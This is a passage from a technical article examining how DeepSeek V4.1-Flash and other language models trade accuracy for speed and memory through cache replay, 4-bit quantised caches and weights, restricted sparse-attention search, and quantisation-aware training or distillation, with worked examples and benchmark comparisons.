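The formula for skipped tokens, ε (o_skipped − o_kept), also gives the size of the first error, where ε is now the share of attention that would have gone to tokens before s. The error will usually be largest for the tokens at the start of the replay, but these are also the first to leave the window, and token 9,873 has left it by the time the model reaches token 10,001. The global cache should also reduce the error. The server keeps the stored global entries unchanged during the replay, so from the third layer upwards a token can still attend to the missing neighbouring tokens if the indexer selects their entries.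 The lowest two layers have only the window, so they cannot compensate this way.

The error carries over to the new tokens. In a model with only window attention, the output of layer ℓ would be exact again from position s + 127ℓ, so the encoder's final output would be inexact only for the first 2,412 new tokens. In V4.1-Flash, the error can reach tokens at any later distance, because the new tokens also write entries to the global cache, which all later tokens can read. These entries stay on disk with the rest.

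The result also depends on where the cached text ends. An agent that waits ten minutes for a tool at every step could trigger a replay each time, and each replay would build on entries that earlier replays had altered. DeepSeek publishes no measurement of repeated replay. It says that encoder replay in general "barely compromises response quality" and elsewhere calls the loss from rebuilding the window state this way negligible.

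### Decoder replay

The server uses bounded replay in the decoder at every prefill, even when nothing is missing from the cache. It takes the encoder's outputs for the last 128 tokens of the prompt, passes them through the 20 decoder layers with the same cut-off, and then starts generating.

The saving is easiest to see for a short message at the end of a long history. A 500-token message takes the encoder 500 × 20 = 10,000 layer passes, counting one per token per layer. By DeepSeek's count, rebuilding the decoder's windows exactly would take another 2,560 × 20 = 51,200 passes, about five times as many. Bounded replay takes 128 × 20 = 2,560. To justify the shortcut, DeepSeek cites Chen and others, who found that information passed through stacked windows fades well before the theoretical limit.

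The error also cannot spread as far as it can in the encoder, because the server never saves the decoder's window state for later requests and the encoder alone supplies the global cache. The error therefore stays in the decoder's windows. By the same count as before, it is gone after about 2,400 generated tokens, apart from its effect on the tokens already chosen. A long chain of reasoning would use mostly exact state, but a two-sentence answer would depend entirely on approximate state.

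DeepSeek calls the effect on quality negligible and says it also simulated the same replay during post-training "for added safety". Post-training follows the initial training on a large corpus and here consists of learning from example answers, reinforcement learning, and a final stage in which the model imitates more than 40 specialised teacher models. Truncated state is the easy case for training described in the section on theory.

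DeepSeek reports no such simulation for encoder replay. The approximation is therefore training-aware in the upper half of the model but, as far as the published account goes, post-hoc in the lower half. This is probably because decoder replay is easier to simulate. Every training example has a point where the prompt ends and the answer begins, so the trainer knows where decoder replay applies. Encoder replay starts wherever a cached text happened to end, so the trainer would have to invent those positions.

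If another operator runs the full decoder over the prompt, the computation is more precise but does not match the one DeepSeek simulated. The size of this mismatch depends partly on how much of post-training used the replay, and DeepSeek does not report that amount.

### A 4-bit global cache

DeepSeek had already trained parts of V4 for low precision. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes quantisation-aware training during post-training for the weights of the expert subnetworks and the queries and keys of the indexer, all at 4 bits. The main cache entries stayed at 8 bits, except for the channels that carry a token's position, which used 16. vLLM's published command for serving V4-Flash matches this, with an 8-bit main cache and a 4-bit indexer cache. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek extended the training to the main cache entries and lowered them to 4 bits.

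The indexer and the main cache use different 4-bit formats because the server uses their contents differently. The server multiplies the indexer's numbers directly in 4-bit form for speed, so they need a format that many processors support. DeepSeek chose the common standard MXFP4, although other formats were more accurate in its tests. The main cache is stored in 4 bits only to save space. The server converts the cached entries back to higher precision before using them in attention, so the hardware doesn't need to support the storage format. DeepSeek could therefore choose a more accurate one, with one 8-bit scale for every 16 channels.

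That format closely follows Nvidia's NVFP4 but leaves out its second scale, which applies to a whole array of numbers and extends the range. DeepSeek argues that the cache doesn't need the extra range. The largest 4-bit value is 6 and the largest scale is 448, so the format can represent values up to 6 × 448 = 2,688. Before the server stores an entry, the model normalises it so that the squares of its 512 channels average 1, then multiplies each channel by a learned weight, the largest of which is about 1. The entry's length as a vector is therefore at most about √512 ≈ 22.6. The model then encodes the token's position by rotating pairs of channels, which doesn't change the length, so no single channel can be much larger than 22.6. The largest value DeepSeek saw in training was around 10.

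The argument is sound, but it concerns overflow, not rounding. If the largest magnitude in a block is 10, the scale is about 1.67, the smallest nonzero magnitude the block can represent is 0.83, and the server rounds everything below about 0.42 to zero. A typical channel has a magnitude of around 1, so this would be a considerable loss for that block. Quantisation-aware training is meant to make the model tolerate such losses, but the range argument is not evidence of how well it works.

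*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that DeepSeek introduced this training for the main cache during post-training, after the model was trained on 45 trillion tokens. The server rounds each cache entry after the position rotation. In DeepSeek's experiments, rounding before the rotation was marginally more accurate, but it would have slowed decoding because the server would have had to rotate the entries each time it read them.

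DeepSeek left the window cache at 8 bits "due to its sensitivity to quantization", but gives no measurements of this sensitivity. Storing the cache at 4.5 bits per number would also have saved little memory, just over 1 MB per conversation out of the roughly 2.6 MB it takes up across all 40 layers. The same change to the main entries saves nearly 600 MB for a text of a million tokens.

### A restricted search for relevant tokens

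The model selects global entries in every layer above the lowest two, but only some of these layers run an indexer. In the decoder, five layers run one, and the other 15 reuse the selection from the nearest indexer below them. Five searches through a million entries for every generated token would still take a lot of computation, so DeepSeek uses a Hierarchical Sparse Indexer. With it, the lowest decoder layer searches the whole text, and the other four indexers search only a pool of candidates.

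The lowest decoder layer scores every position and picks the best 512 for its own attention. It also divides the text into blocks of eight positions, gives each block the score of its best position, and puts the 2,048 highest-scoring blocks into the pool. Using the best score rather than the average lets a single relevant token give its block a high score. The pool holds at most 2,048 × 8 = 16,384 positions, and each later indexer picks its own 512 from these. For a text of 1,048,576 tokens, the five indexers together compute about 1.1 million scores per generated token, compared with 5.2 million if each searched every position.

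At that length the pool covers one position in 64, and a later layer may need a position that the lowest decoder layer did not choose. For example, if a user asks what penalty applies to the party named in clause 4 of a contract, the model has to find the name and then the penalty for that party. If the first search is for clause 4, the pool may not include the passage about the penalty when a later layer needs it. The encoder's three indexers each search the whole text and may already have connected the two passages, so this example only illustrates how the restriction could fail.

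DeepSeek introduced the pool in post-training and applied the same restriction in training and in serving, so the later indexers learned to choose from the candidates they would have when served. DeepSeek trained the model with sparse attention from the beginning, on sequences of 64,000 tokens and without the warm-up on full attention that MiniMax uses. The selection of 512 entries is therefore part of the reference computation, and only the pool is an approximation. Removing the pool and letting every indexer search everything would create a mismatch with post-training.

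As LMSYS notes, the pool excludes nothing when all the available positions fit into it. A benchmark in which each prompt and its answer total fewer than 16,384 tokens therefore cannot show any effect from the pool.

### State computed with older weights

Post-training also involved an approximation that ordinary serving does not. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many answers at once, and some take far longer than others. Once DeepSeek has enough finished answers, it interrupts the rest, updates the weights, and then resumes the interrupted answers. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the resumed model reuses the KV cache saved at the interruption. The updated model therefore attends to keys and values that the old weights computed, a combination that no single version of the model would have produced.

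DeepSeek did this to avoid repeating prefill. It caps how much of the training data may come from earlier versions of the model, and it leaves tokens that are too old out of the weight updates. These measures limit the mismatch but don't remove it, since a recent token may still have been generated with an older cache. DeepSeek does not report how recomputing the cache exactly would have changed the result.

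### Evidence for the quality claims

DeepSeek gives figures for the storage and computation that the four approximations save, but none for the quality that any one of them costs.

| Approximation | When it takes effect | Adaptation in training | DeepSeek's statement on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit global cache | Whenever the server reads global entries | Rounding simulated in post-training | "only marginal performance degradation" |
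| Candidate pool | Above 16,384 positions | Same restriction in post-training | No separate statement |
| Decoder replay | At every prefill | Replay simulated in post-training | "only a negligible impact on response quality" |
| Encoder replay | After the window state has expired | None reported | "barely compromises response quality"; "only negligible performance degradation" |

The benchmark scores in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* compare whole models. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, V4-Flash solved 54.4 per cent of the tasks and V4.1-Flash solved 74.2 per cent. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work on a computer's command line, the score rose from 82.7 to 90.6 per cent. The approximations evidently did not prevent a large improvement. But V4.1-Flash also has nearly twice as many main weights as V4-Flash, a different architecture and more training data, and the gains from these changes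 could hide a loss of several points caused by the approximations.

LongBench-V2, the only benchmark that DeepSeek labels as a test of long context, is even less informative, because DeepSeek ran it on the base models, before post-training. DeepSeek had therefore not yet introduced the candidate pool or trained the model for the 4-bit main cache. V4.1-Flash scored 45.2, V4-Flash 44.7 and the much larger V4-Pro 51.5.

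To separate the unavoidable loss of quality from an approximation from the loss caused by the mismatch, DeepSeek would need to post-train one version of the model with the approximation and one without, then serve each version both ways. Comparing the two versions under the approximation would show how much the adaptation helped, and comparing the adapted version under the approximation with the other version under exact computation would show how much loss remains. DeepSeek has published neither comparison. Its wording suggests that it had found decoder replay harmless before it decided to simulate it. If so, training had almost nothing to recover, as with 8-bit rounding in LLM-QAT, and this case provides little evidence about what such training can do when an approximation is harmful.

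A model can still fail occasionally when the average loss is negligible. DeepSeek reports no systematic degradation in its internal tests, but it lists selection errors and approximate reconstruction among the model's limitations and warns that they "may still cause capability degradation in untested boundary cases". It plans more stress tests of retrieval over long texts and of the points at which a server resumes from a cache.

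### Tests by other groups

LMSYS engineers built both forms of replay into SGLang and tested the model with replay off and on, using AIME 2026, a mathematics competition for school students. The model got 453 of 480 answers right (94.4 per cent) both times. Assuming the answers are independent, the margin of error on the difference is about 3 percentage points, so the result rules out a large loss in accuracy but not a small one.

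AIME is also an easy test of replay. A problem is usually a short paragraph, so many prompts are barely longer than the 128-token window, and replay leaves out few or no tokens. The answers are long, averaging between 4,600 and 11,400 tokens in DeepSeek's runs on AIME 2026, depending on how much reasoning the user requested. Most of such an answer comes after the first 2,400 tokens, when any error in the decoder's windows has passed. A harder test would use a long prompt and a short answer that depends on the passage just before the cut. For encoder replay, the tester would also have to delete the saved window state before asking the question.

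LMSYS measured speed on longer prompts, in batches of eight prompts of about 8,000 tokens each. Decoder replay made prefill 1.56 times as fast on one set of Nvidia processors and 1.37 times as fast on another. Both speedups are smaller than the factor of nearly 1.9 that counting layer passes alone would suggest.

The SGLang version also differs slightly from the procedure DeepSeek describes. DeepSeek passes only the last 128 tokens through the decoder, whereas SGLang runs the lowest decoder layer over the whole prompt and only the layers above it on the last 128 tokens. In SGLang, decoder replay therefore leaves the lowest layer's outputs unaffected for all 128 tokens, rather than for only one as in DeepSeek's procedure. This should make SGLang's approximation a little more accurate, but it is not quite the one DeepSeek says it simulated. Neither group reports whether the difference matters.

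Researchers often judge a change to a model by the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of a given text. They can't do this with decoder replay on, because most of the prompt never passes through the upper layers and the model produces no probabilities for that part. SGLang does not support requests for these probabilities when decoder replay is on. Researchers have to compare generated answers instead, which takes many more samples to reveal a small difference.

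SGLang leaves both forms of replay off by default, while vLLM's serving recipe for V4.1-Flash, from October 2026, describes decoder replay as on by default for AMD processors. The recipe warns that builds for these processors from before 13 October lack the code that limits the window during replay, and crash the first time a request matches a cached text. A fault that made a build read the wrong keys without crashing would be harder to notice, because an operator could easily mistake the result for the expected effect of the approximation.

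The recipe also describes a small check of cached state. The testers moved the cache out of the processor's memory and loaded it back six times, three times from main memory and three times from disk after restarting the server, and got the same answers as from a fresh computation. The model also answered 31 of 32 school-level arithmetic problems correctly. Storing and reloading the cache is an exact operation, and these results are evidence that vLLM does it faithfully, but they are not evidence that replay is harmless.

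On 17 October DeepSeek released new weights with the same architecture, and it reports that they raise the score on the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0 from 31.2 to 42.3 per cent. vLLM now recommends the new weights but has not repeated the measurements it made on the September ones. The LMSYS comparison of replay also dates from September. The effect of an approximation depends on the weights as well as the architecture, so operators who switch to the new weights cannot assume that the earlier results still hold.

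## Experiments on low-precision weights and caches

DeepSeek's account does not show how much the company gained by training for a 4-bit cache. Researchers can measure this kind of gain by switching rounding on or off in training and in serving, then testing each combination. They usually make several versions of one finished model. They round one without further training. They train another on ordinary text while its numbers are rounded, a method called quantisation-aware training (QAT). In quantisation-aware distillation (QAD), they train a third to imitate the unrounded original while its own numbers are rounded. They then serve every version in the same format and compare its test scores with the original's.

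### One training step

*QATFactory* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes training code that follows the rounding rules of particular serving engines. On each forward pass, the code rounds and restores a layer's inputs as well as its weights. The multiplication runs in 16 bits, so a developer can train for a 4-bit format on processors that have no 4-bit arithmetic. As is usual in QAT, the code updates the full-precision weights.

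The four numbers rounded in the first section, (0.9, −2.3, 0.2, 5.1), can serve as the weights of one neuron whose inputs are all 1. The exact output is 3.9, while the rounded weights, (0.85, −2.55, 0, 5.1), give 3.4. If the loss is half the squared distance from 3.9, its slope with respect to the output is −0.5. Every input is 1, so the slope with respect to each weight is also −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.05, the trainer adds 0.025 to each full-precision weight, giving (0.925, −2.275, 0.225, 5.125).

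On the next forward pass, the scale is 5.125 / 6, or about 0.854. The third weight is now slightly more than a quarter of the scale, so it rounds to half the scale, 0.427, instead of 0. The output becomes 3.84, and the error falls from 0.5 to 0.06, almost entirely because of the change in how the third weight rounds. The unrounded weights, which the trainer never evaluated, would give 4.0, further from the target than the rounded output.

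### Imitating the original model

In ordinary QAT, the loss is the cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability the model gives to the actual next token. In distillation, the loss at each position is the KL divergence of the rounded copy's probabilities, q, from the original's, p, so it depends on the probabilities of all the tokens in the vocabulary.

Suppose that the original gives three candidate tokens the probabilities p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the copy gives them q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The divergence is 0.085. Its slope with respect to the copy's raw scores is q − p, or (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1), so the update raises the first token's score and lowers the others. If the training text continues with the second token, the slopes under cross-entropy are (0.5, −0.7, 0.2), so the update raises the second token's score, although the copy already gives that token a higher probability than the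 original does. Over many examples, the two losses move the copy in the same direction only if the training text resembles what the original would have written.

In *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery*, Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues (2026) compared QAT with distillation at the chip maker NVIDIA, which developed both the 4-bit format and most of the models tested. They trained rounded versions of Llama Nemotron Super V1, a model with 49 billion weights, on about 0.3 billion tokens. On held-out text, the QAT version had the same cross-entropy as the original, 0.408, and the distilled version was slightly worse at 0.416. But QAT changed the model's distribution over tokens much more, with a KL divergence from the original of 0.311, compared with 0.004 after distillation. Xin and colleagues describe QAT as effectively an additional stage of post-training.

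The choice between distillation and QAT matters most for models that have been through reinforcement learning. AceReason Nemotron 1.1 7B, a model for mathematics and programming, scored 63.5 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition before rounding and 58.7 after post-hoc rounding. Distillation brought the score back up to 62.0, but QAT lowered it to 46.1, well below the score from post-hoc rounding alone. The training text came from an earlier stage of the model's development, and QAT moved the model back towards that stage. For a vision-language model with only one stage of supervised post-training, the two methods did about equally well.

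Distillation also depends little on the training text. AceReason's mathematics score recovered just as well when Xin and colleagues trained on code alone, and even training on random tokens left the model about as good as post-hoc rounding had. However, for each experiment they took the ten checkpoints with the lowest validation loss and kept the one with the best average on the benchmarks they report. Post-hoc rounding has no checkpoints to choose from, so this selection favours the trained versions. It cannot explain QAT's poor result, because QAT's checkpoints were selected the same way.

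Any gain from distillation in LLM-QAT must come from adapting to the rounding, even though the post-hoc models it was compared with received no extra training. LLM-QAT distills from the original model, and an unrounded copy of that model already matches it exactly. The copy's loss and gradient would be zero, so further training of this kind would leave it unchanged, and rounding it afterwards would reproduce the post-hoc model.

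### How much training recovers

Xu and colleagues, many of whom work at the model-serving company Together AI, tested their own method on Qwen3.5-9B in two formats, NVFP4 and MXFP4. Both use the same 4-bit values, but NVFP4 has a finely graded scale for every 16 numbers, while MXFP4 has a scale for every 32 that must be a power of two. In the example block, where the ideal scale is 0.85, MXFP4 would use a scale of 1 and round the 5.1 to 6. The averages below cover eight benchmarks, and all rounded versions were served with 4-bit weights and activations.

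| Version of Qwen3.5-9B | NVFP4 | MXFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrounded | 71.7 | 71.7 |
| Rounded to the nearest value | 65.4 | 44.3 |
| Rounded with GPTQ | 63.3 | 56.4 |
| Distilled with only the weights rounded | 68.9 | 57.8 |
| Distilled with weights and activations rounded | 68.9 | 66.0 |

The last two rows are a direct test of train-deploy mismatch, because the models differ only in whether training included the rounding of activations. In MXFP4, leaving out this rounding lowered the average score by 8.2 points. In NVFP4, leaving it out made no difference to the average, and the model trained without it stayed slightly closer to the original, with a KL divergence of 0.068 against 0.075. For a second model, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B, NVFP4 training without the rounding gave the higher average. Xu and colleagues see a trade-off between matching how the model is served and keeping training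 stable. A likely reason is that simulated rounding also makes the gradients less accurate, so including it is worthwhile only if rounding does enough harm when the model is served.

Scores fell most on tasks with long answers. Rounding to the nearest MXFP4 value reduced the score on WinoGrande, a test with short answers, from 90.3 to 84.0. The score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 82.3 to 15.3, and on AIME 2025 from 50.7 to 1.3. This pattern would be expected if small errors accumulate as the model generates text. Distillation raised the LiveCodeBench score to 72.3. Xu and colleagues also found that, for the same number of training tokens, training on sequences of 32,000 tokens gave an average score 1.9 points higher than training on sequences of 4,000.

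Differences of this size may be noise. In another of their experiments, the distilled 4-bit version of MiniMax M2.7, a model with 230 billion weights, averaged 69.1, while the 8-bit model it was trained to imitate averaged 66.9. A model has no obvious way to surpass another by imitating it, so the difference probably comes from noise in tests such as AIME, which has only 30 problems a year.

The points still missing after training are not all unavoidable. Standard QAT stretches the grid from the smallest to the largest weight in each group. Counathe, Athiwaratkun and colleagues (2026), in *QUASAR*, try 15 ranges at every training step, from 30 to 100 per cent of the full width. For each range they fit the scale and offset that minimise

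Σᵢ hᵢ (rᵢ − wᵢ)²,

where wᵢ is the full-precision weight, rᵢ the rounded one, and hᵢ a running average of the squared slope. The average stands in for the curvature, so the grid fits sensitive weights closely and clips outliers that matter little. With 2-bit weights, they report average accuracy 13.3 points above the best competing training method when distilling. A better grid can thus lower a cost that training on a poor grid would have left in place.

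### Current releases

Developers now ship models trained this way. In April 2025, *Gemma 3 QAT Models* (Yvinec and Culliton, 2025) presented such versions of Google's Gemma 3 for home graphics cards. *Gemma 4 QAT models* (Lacombe and Sanseviero, 2026) announced their successors in June 2026. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Google DeepMind, 2026), the largest model's weights shrink from 64 to 19.2 GB in Q4_0, a 4-bit format used by llama.cpp, which runs models on ordinary computers. A separate format for phones mixes 2-bit and 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations and reduces the smallest model from 4.6 to 0.8 GB.

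These figures come from Google, which also describes the effect on quality as "minimal". The report's main benchmark tables list each model only once, so they do not show how much the rounding affected quality. Counathe and colleagues compared Google's QAT version of the 4.5-billion-weight model with a version they had distilled on about 600 million tokens. They report that theirs had a 66 per cent lower KL divergence and an average accuracy 1.8 points higher. They have an interest in the result, and Google may not have trained its version to stay as close as possible to the original.

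OpenAI post-trained its gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, with the weights of their expert subnetworks in MXFP4. Those weights make up over 90 per cent of the total, and the larger model fits on one 80 GB processor. The Chinese company Moonshot AI post-trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with the expert weights rounded to 4-bit integers. It reports that this roughly doubles generation speed, and it gives all its benchmark scores at that precision. Such scores describe the model that users get, but measuring the effect of rounding on performance would require an unrounded version for comparison.

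NVIDIA published such a comparison for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a model with 30 billion weights, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. NVIDIA (2026) stored most weights in 4 bits, which reduced the model from 66 to about 22 GB, and left the activations unrounded. It rounded early versions more harshly than it would have without distillation, aiming for a post-hoc model that kept 95 to 99 per cent of the original's scores. For each version, it reports the median, across benchmarks, of the rounded model's score divided by the original model's score.

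On an early checkpoint, distillation raised this median from 96.33 to 99.72 per cent in 200 training steps. On a later one, it raised the median from 95.84 to 98.53 per cent. NVIDIA chose gentler rounding for the final model, and the post-hoc version kept 99.24 per cent, compared with 98.97 per cent for the distilled version. Distillation beat post-hoc rounding on eight of the 16 benchmarks in the final comparison and lost on the other eight. The early results suggest that distillation helps when rounding causes larger losses, but the final results show no clear benefit when the losses are small.

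NVIDIA emphasises gains in programming and agent tasks, but its documents report conflicting results for some of them. In the post on distillation, the 4-bit model scores 25.84 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and the unrounded model scores 24.44. In the model card, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B A3B*, the 4-bit model scores lower, at 23.46 against 24.58. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a programming test, the post reports a gain and the card a loss, and the unrounded model's score is 37.13 in one document and 39.33 in the other. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, gave the 4-bit version 24 on its general index and found minimal degradation. This is consistent with NVIDIA's overall result but does not confirm any of the individual gains.

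### Missing the trained grid

A model trained for one quantization grid can lose much of the benefit of that training if the server uses a slightly different grid. Unsloth, a company that prepares models for home use, reports in *Gemma 4 QAT* that llama.cpp's standard conversion of Google's QAT weights to Q4_0 reproduced only 24.77 per cent of the bytes exactly. The mismatch arose because Google and llama.cpp stored the scales in different 16-bit formats and the converter did not choose the scales well.

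For example, training might place a block's weights on a grid with steps of 0.1, where the largest weight in the block is 0.7. A converter that always assigns the largest weight to code 8 would then use steps of 0.0875 and change a weight of 0.3 to 0.2625. Both grids use 4 bits, but the converter's grid does not contain most of the trained values.

With corrected scales, Unsloth matched 99.96 per cent of the bytes. For the smallest Gemma 4 model, the average KL divergence from the 16-bit QAT weights fell from 0.051 to 0.0017. For the 26-billion-weight model, the share of positions at which both versions ranked the same token first rose from 70.2 to 85.6 per cent. These are Unsloth's measurements of its own product. It is unclear why the two versions of the larger model still rank different tokens first so often.

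Serving engines can introduce similar errors by combining layers. vLLM and SGLang merge the matrices that produce queries, keys and values into one, and in NVFP4 the merged matrix has a single overall scale. Xu and colleagues therefore make the three matrices share one overall scale during training.

An operator could also skip the rounding and run the full-precision weights that the trainer kept. This makes the output worse in the one-neuron example but would improve it in the two-weight example from the section on theory. There, training from (0.05, 0) leaves the full-precision weights near (0.5, 0.45), and their sum is closer to the ideal 0.9 than the rounded sum of 1. In theory, then, this reverse test could make the output better or worse.

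Few published results show how models trained for low-precision weights perform at higher precision. Unsloth offers one 4-bit file for most uses of each Gemma 4 QAT model and says that higher precisions "degrade accuracy rather than improve it". That would be consistent with a model that has adapted to the 4-bit grid. But Google's 16-bit QAT weights already appear to lie on that grid, since Unsloth could reproduce them almost exactly from 4-bit codes. Running them in 16 bits therefore repeats the computation with rounded weights and does not test the weights from before rounding. A clean test of whether the model does worse without rounding would need the trainer's full-precision copy of the weights.

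### What training changes in the weights

Training at 4 bits can succeed while changing the weights very little. NVIDIA gives a learning rate of 0.000005. If it used Adam, the usual optimiser, each step would move a weight by roughly that much at most, so 200 steps could move it by about 0.001. Many weights in language models have magnitudes of a few hundredths. In a block whose largest weight is 0.06, the smallest gap between 4-bit values is 0.005, so a weight could move by only about a fifth of that gap. Most weights would still round to the same 4-bit value, and training would mainly change the rounding of weights that were already near a threshold. It has its effect by adjusting many small roundings together so that their errors cancel in the output.

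Fewer bits leave less room for such small adjustments. On a range from −1 to 1, evenly spaced levels are 0.13 apart at 4 bits, 0.29 at 3 bits and 0.67 at 2 bits. A 2-bit grid contains only −1, −0.33, 0.33 and 1, so a weight of 0.05 has to become 0.33 or −0.33. *ParetoQ* (2025) compares training methods at 1 to 4 bits and finds that the way models learn changes sharply between 3 and 2 bits. The trained model stays close to its starting point at 3 bits and above, but at 2 bits and below its internal representations change drastically, so training has to rebuild part of the model rather than make small corrections.

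The rebuilt models can still be useful. *ParetoQ* reports that 2-bit and 3-bit models perform about equally well and often surpass 4-bit models that take up the same amount of memory. Eight gigabytes hold 16 billion weights at 4 bits or 32 billion at 2 bits, and the extra weights can make up for the lower precision. The comparison doesn't measure how closely a 2-bit model reproduces the model it came from.

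### Longer training and rounding damage

Developers are training models on ever more text, which may make rounding the models' weights more harmful. In the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024), rounding the weights after training did more damage to models trained on more tokens and less to models with more weights. The paper concluded that beyond some point, more training data would make the rounded model worse even as the unrounded model kept improving.

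*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion, that low-bit quantization harms undertrained models less. It uses the Pythia models, which have public checkpoints from throughout training, up to 300 billion tokens. It rounds checkpoints to 2, 3 and 4 bits with GPTQ and measures the change in loss. Armstrong's results for Pythia-160m, described in the section on theory, show the same pattern.

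These checkpoints do not isolate the effect of data, because the learning rate also fell as training went on. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, which covers much longer training runs, found that the damage rose once the learning rate fell, largely regardless of the amount of data. If so, developers who manage the learning rate well could train for longer without making the model more fragile. The Pythia results still accurately describe those models, but they do not establish that more text caused the damage.

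Quantization-aware training (QAT), which trains with rounding switched on, still leaves a gap relative to unrounded training. In *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that this gap also widened with more training tokens and larger blocks, and narrowed with larger models. Such laws describe the training methods and grids used to fit them. Counathe and colleagues' improvement with a better grid shows that the gap can shrink at a fixed model size and amount of data.

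### Rounded caches

A developer can round the weights once and inspect the result, but the server has to round cache entries as they arrive because they depend on the user's text. LLM-QAT trained for a 4-bit cache as early as 2023, but it also rounded the weights and activations, so its 17-point gain does not show how much the cache contributed. Developers have been more careful with caches than with weights. NVIDIA tried a recipe with a 4-bit cache for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning but chose one with an 8-bit cache for the final model, and Google also assumes 8 bits in its memory figures for Gemma 4. DeepSeek is an exception because it uses a 4-bit main cache, which it trained for during post-training.

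Rounding affects keys and values differently. Attention multiplies an error in a token's value by that token's weight, and independent errors partly average out. If attention is spread evenly over 100 tokens, the typical error in the output is a tenth of the typical error in a single value. An error in a key changes the token's score and, through the exponential, its weight relative to the other tokens, as in the example in the first section.

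The same rounding error in a key does more harm in a longer text. Suppose one token holds the answer, its attention score is 12 higher than every other token's, and rounding reduces that lead to 11. With 1,000 other tokens, its share of the attention falls from 99.4 to 98.4 per cent, but with 100,000 it falls from 62 to 37 per cent. A benchmark that uses short texts can therefore miss an error that would matter in a long contract.

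Keys also tend to have a few channels with very large values, which coarsen the grid for their neighbours. Many methods deal with these outliers by rotation. The server multiplies the vector x by an orthogonal matrix U, which changes the direction of a vector but not its length, rounds the result, and rotates it back:

x̂ = Uᵀ Q(Ux).

For the vector (8, 1, −1, 0), a 2-bit grid with four evenly spaced levels from the smallest value to the largest has levels at −1, 2, 5 and 8. Rounding changes the 1 to 2 and the 0 to −1, so the squared errors add up to 2. A simple rotation turns the vector into (4, 3, 5, 4). The levels are now only 0.67 apart, and the squared errors add up to 0.22. Rotating back preserves lengths, so the total squared error stays at 0.22.

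Rotation helps less when blocks are small, because an outlier then affects fewer neighbouring values. Xin and colleagues cite findings that, for this reason, common post-hoc methods often fail to improve on plain NVFP4.

*Residual Quant* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to compress the cache of a looped model without retraining it. Looped models run the same layers several times and store separate keys and values for each pass. Ouro-1.4B, which makes four passes, solves 75.0 per cent of the MATH500 problems with an unrounded cache and 27.8 per cent with plain 2-bit rounding. Because the passes produce similar vectors, the method stores the vectors from the last pass and only the differences from them for the other passes, all in 2 bits. This raised the score to 57.2 per cent. Rescaling the last pass before taking the differences raised it to 60.6 per cent, and rotation raised it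 to 71.6 per cent. With 4 bits for the last pass, the model scored 76.0 per cent and the cache was still 80.7 per cent smaller than the original.

With 500 problems, the difference between 75.0 and 76.0 could be due to chance, but the recovery of nearly 50 points is too large for that, and it came entirely from better ways of storing the numbers. Plain 2-bit rounding would therefore be a poor baseline for judging a model trained for a rounded cache. The similarity between passes is specific to looped models, so other models may gain less.

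Long contexts remain a problem even when the developer trains the model for rounding. NVIDIA found that it had to distil on sequences of about 522,000 tokens to preserve Nemotron's performance on long texts. Even so, the score on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, was 52.38 for the original model, 50.00 after post-hoc rounding and 48.50 after distillation. This model combined 4-bit weights with an 8-bit cache, so these scores don't show which of the two caused the loss.

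### What averages miss

On NVIDIA's later intermediate checkpoint, the distilled model scored 12.90 on GDPval, a test of professional work, almost a third below the original's 18.60. The post-hoc version scored 16.46. The median ratio of 98.53 per cent did not reflect the distilled model's loss, because the median of nine results is the fifth highest, here the ratio for AA-LCR.

A higher score can also mean that a model has departed from the original. The original version of the same checkpoint scored 62.24 on a measure of how well a model avoids making up answers. Post-hoc rounding raised this to 69.02, and distillation brought it back to 64.67. NVIDIA's table lists the difference as a loss of 4.35 points for distillation, although the distilled model behaves more like the original it was meant to reproduce. Distillation is the better choice here for an operator who wants an unchanged model,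 but rounding is better for one who wants the highest score.

Unsloth's corrected version of the 12-billion-weight Gemma 4 model has an average per-token KL divergence of 0.13 from the 16-bit QAT weights, but the divergence is at least 9.27 at the worst 0.1% of positions. If the 16-bit model is certain of a token, a divergence of 9.27 means that the rounded model gives that token a probability of about 1 in 10,000. An answer of several thousand tokens would contain a few such positions. Most may be harmless, but some could matter, for example by restoring knowledge that a developer had trained the model to forget.

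## Experiments on restricted retrieval in attention

A layer with sparse attention reads only the k highest-scoring entries and a window of recent tokens. It can score tokens individually or in blocks of neighbours. Searching by block is less precise, but processors read contiguous memory much faster than scattered entries. Researchers have measured how much of the damage from bad selections training the model with the search switched on can prevent.

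### A search that misses its target

Suppose a layer can attend to 16 tokens in four blocks, and the third token of block A holds the answer. The scores below are qᵢ·kⱼ / √d from the attention formula.

| Block | Scores | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 6, 0 | 1.5 | 6 |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Local window | 1, 1, 1, 1 | always read | always read |

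Full attention puts 89 per cent of its weight on the answer, which is in block A. A sparse layer that ranks blocks by their average score, and keeps only the top one plus the window, selects block B instead. It then gives B 73 per cent of the weight and the window 27 per cent. The skipped blocks held 91 per cent of the full attention weight, but the output doesn't show that they were left out, because the new weights still add up to one. Ranking blocks by their highest score, as in the candidate pool of V4.1-Flash, would select A and give the answer 97 per cent of the weight.

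If a model's attention is restricted only after training, a query that skips the block holding the answer can't retrieve it at that layer, although another head or layer may still find it. During training only the token's own key mattered, so nothing rewarded a high average score for the block around it. Training with the search on can make useful blocks easier to find. But a query that skips a block sends that block no gradient, so the model has to learn from other queries or from a separate loss for the search.

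### Training with sparse attention from the start

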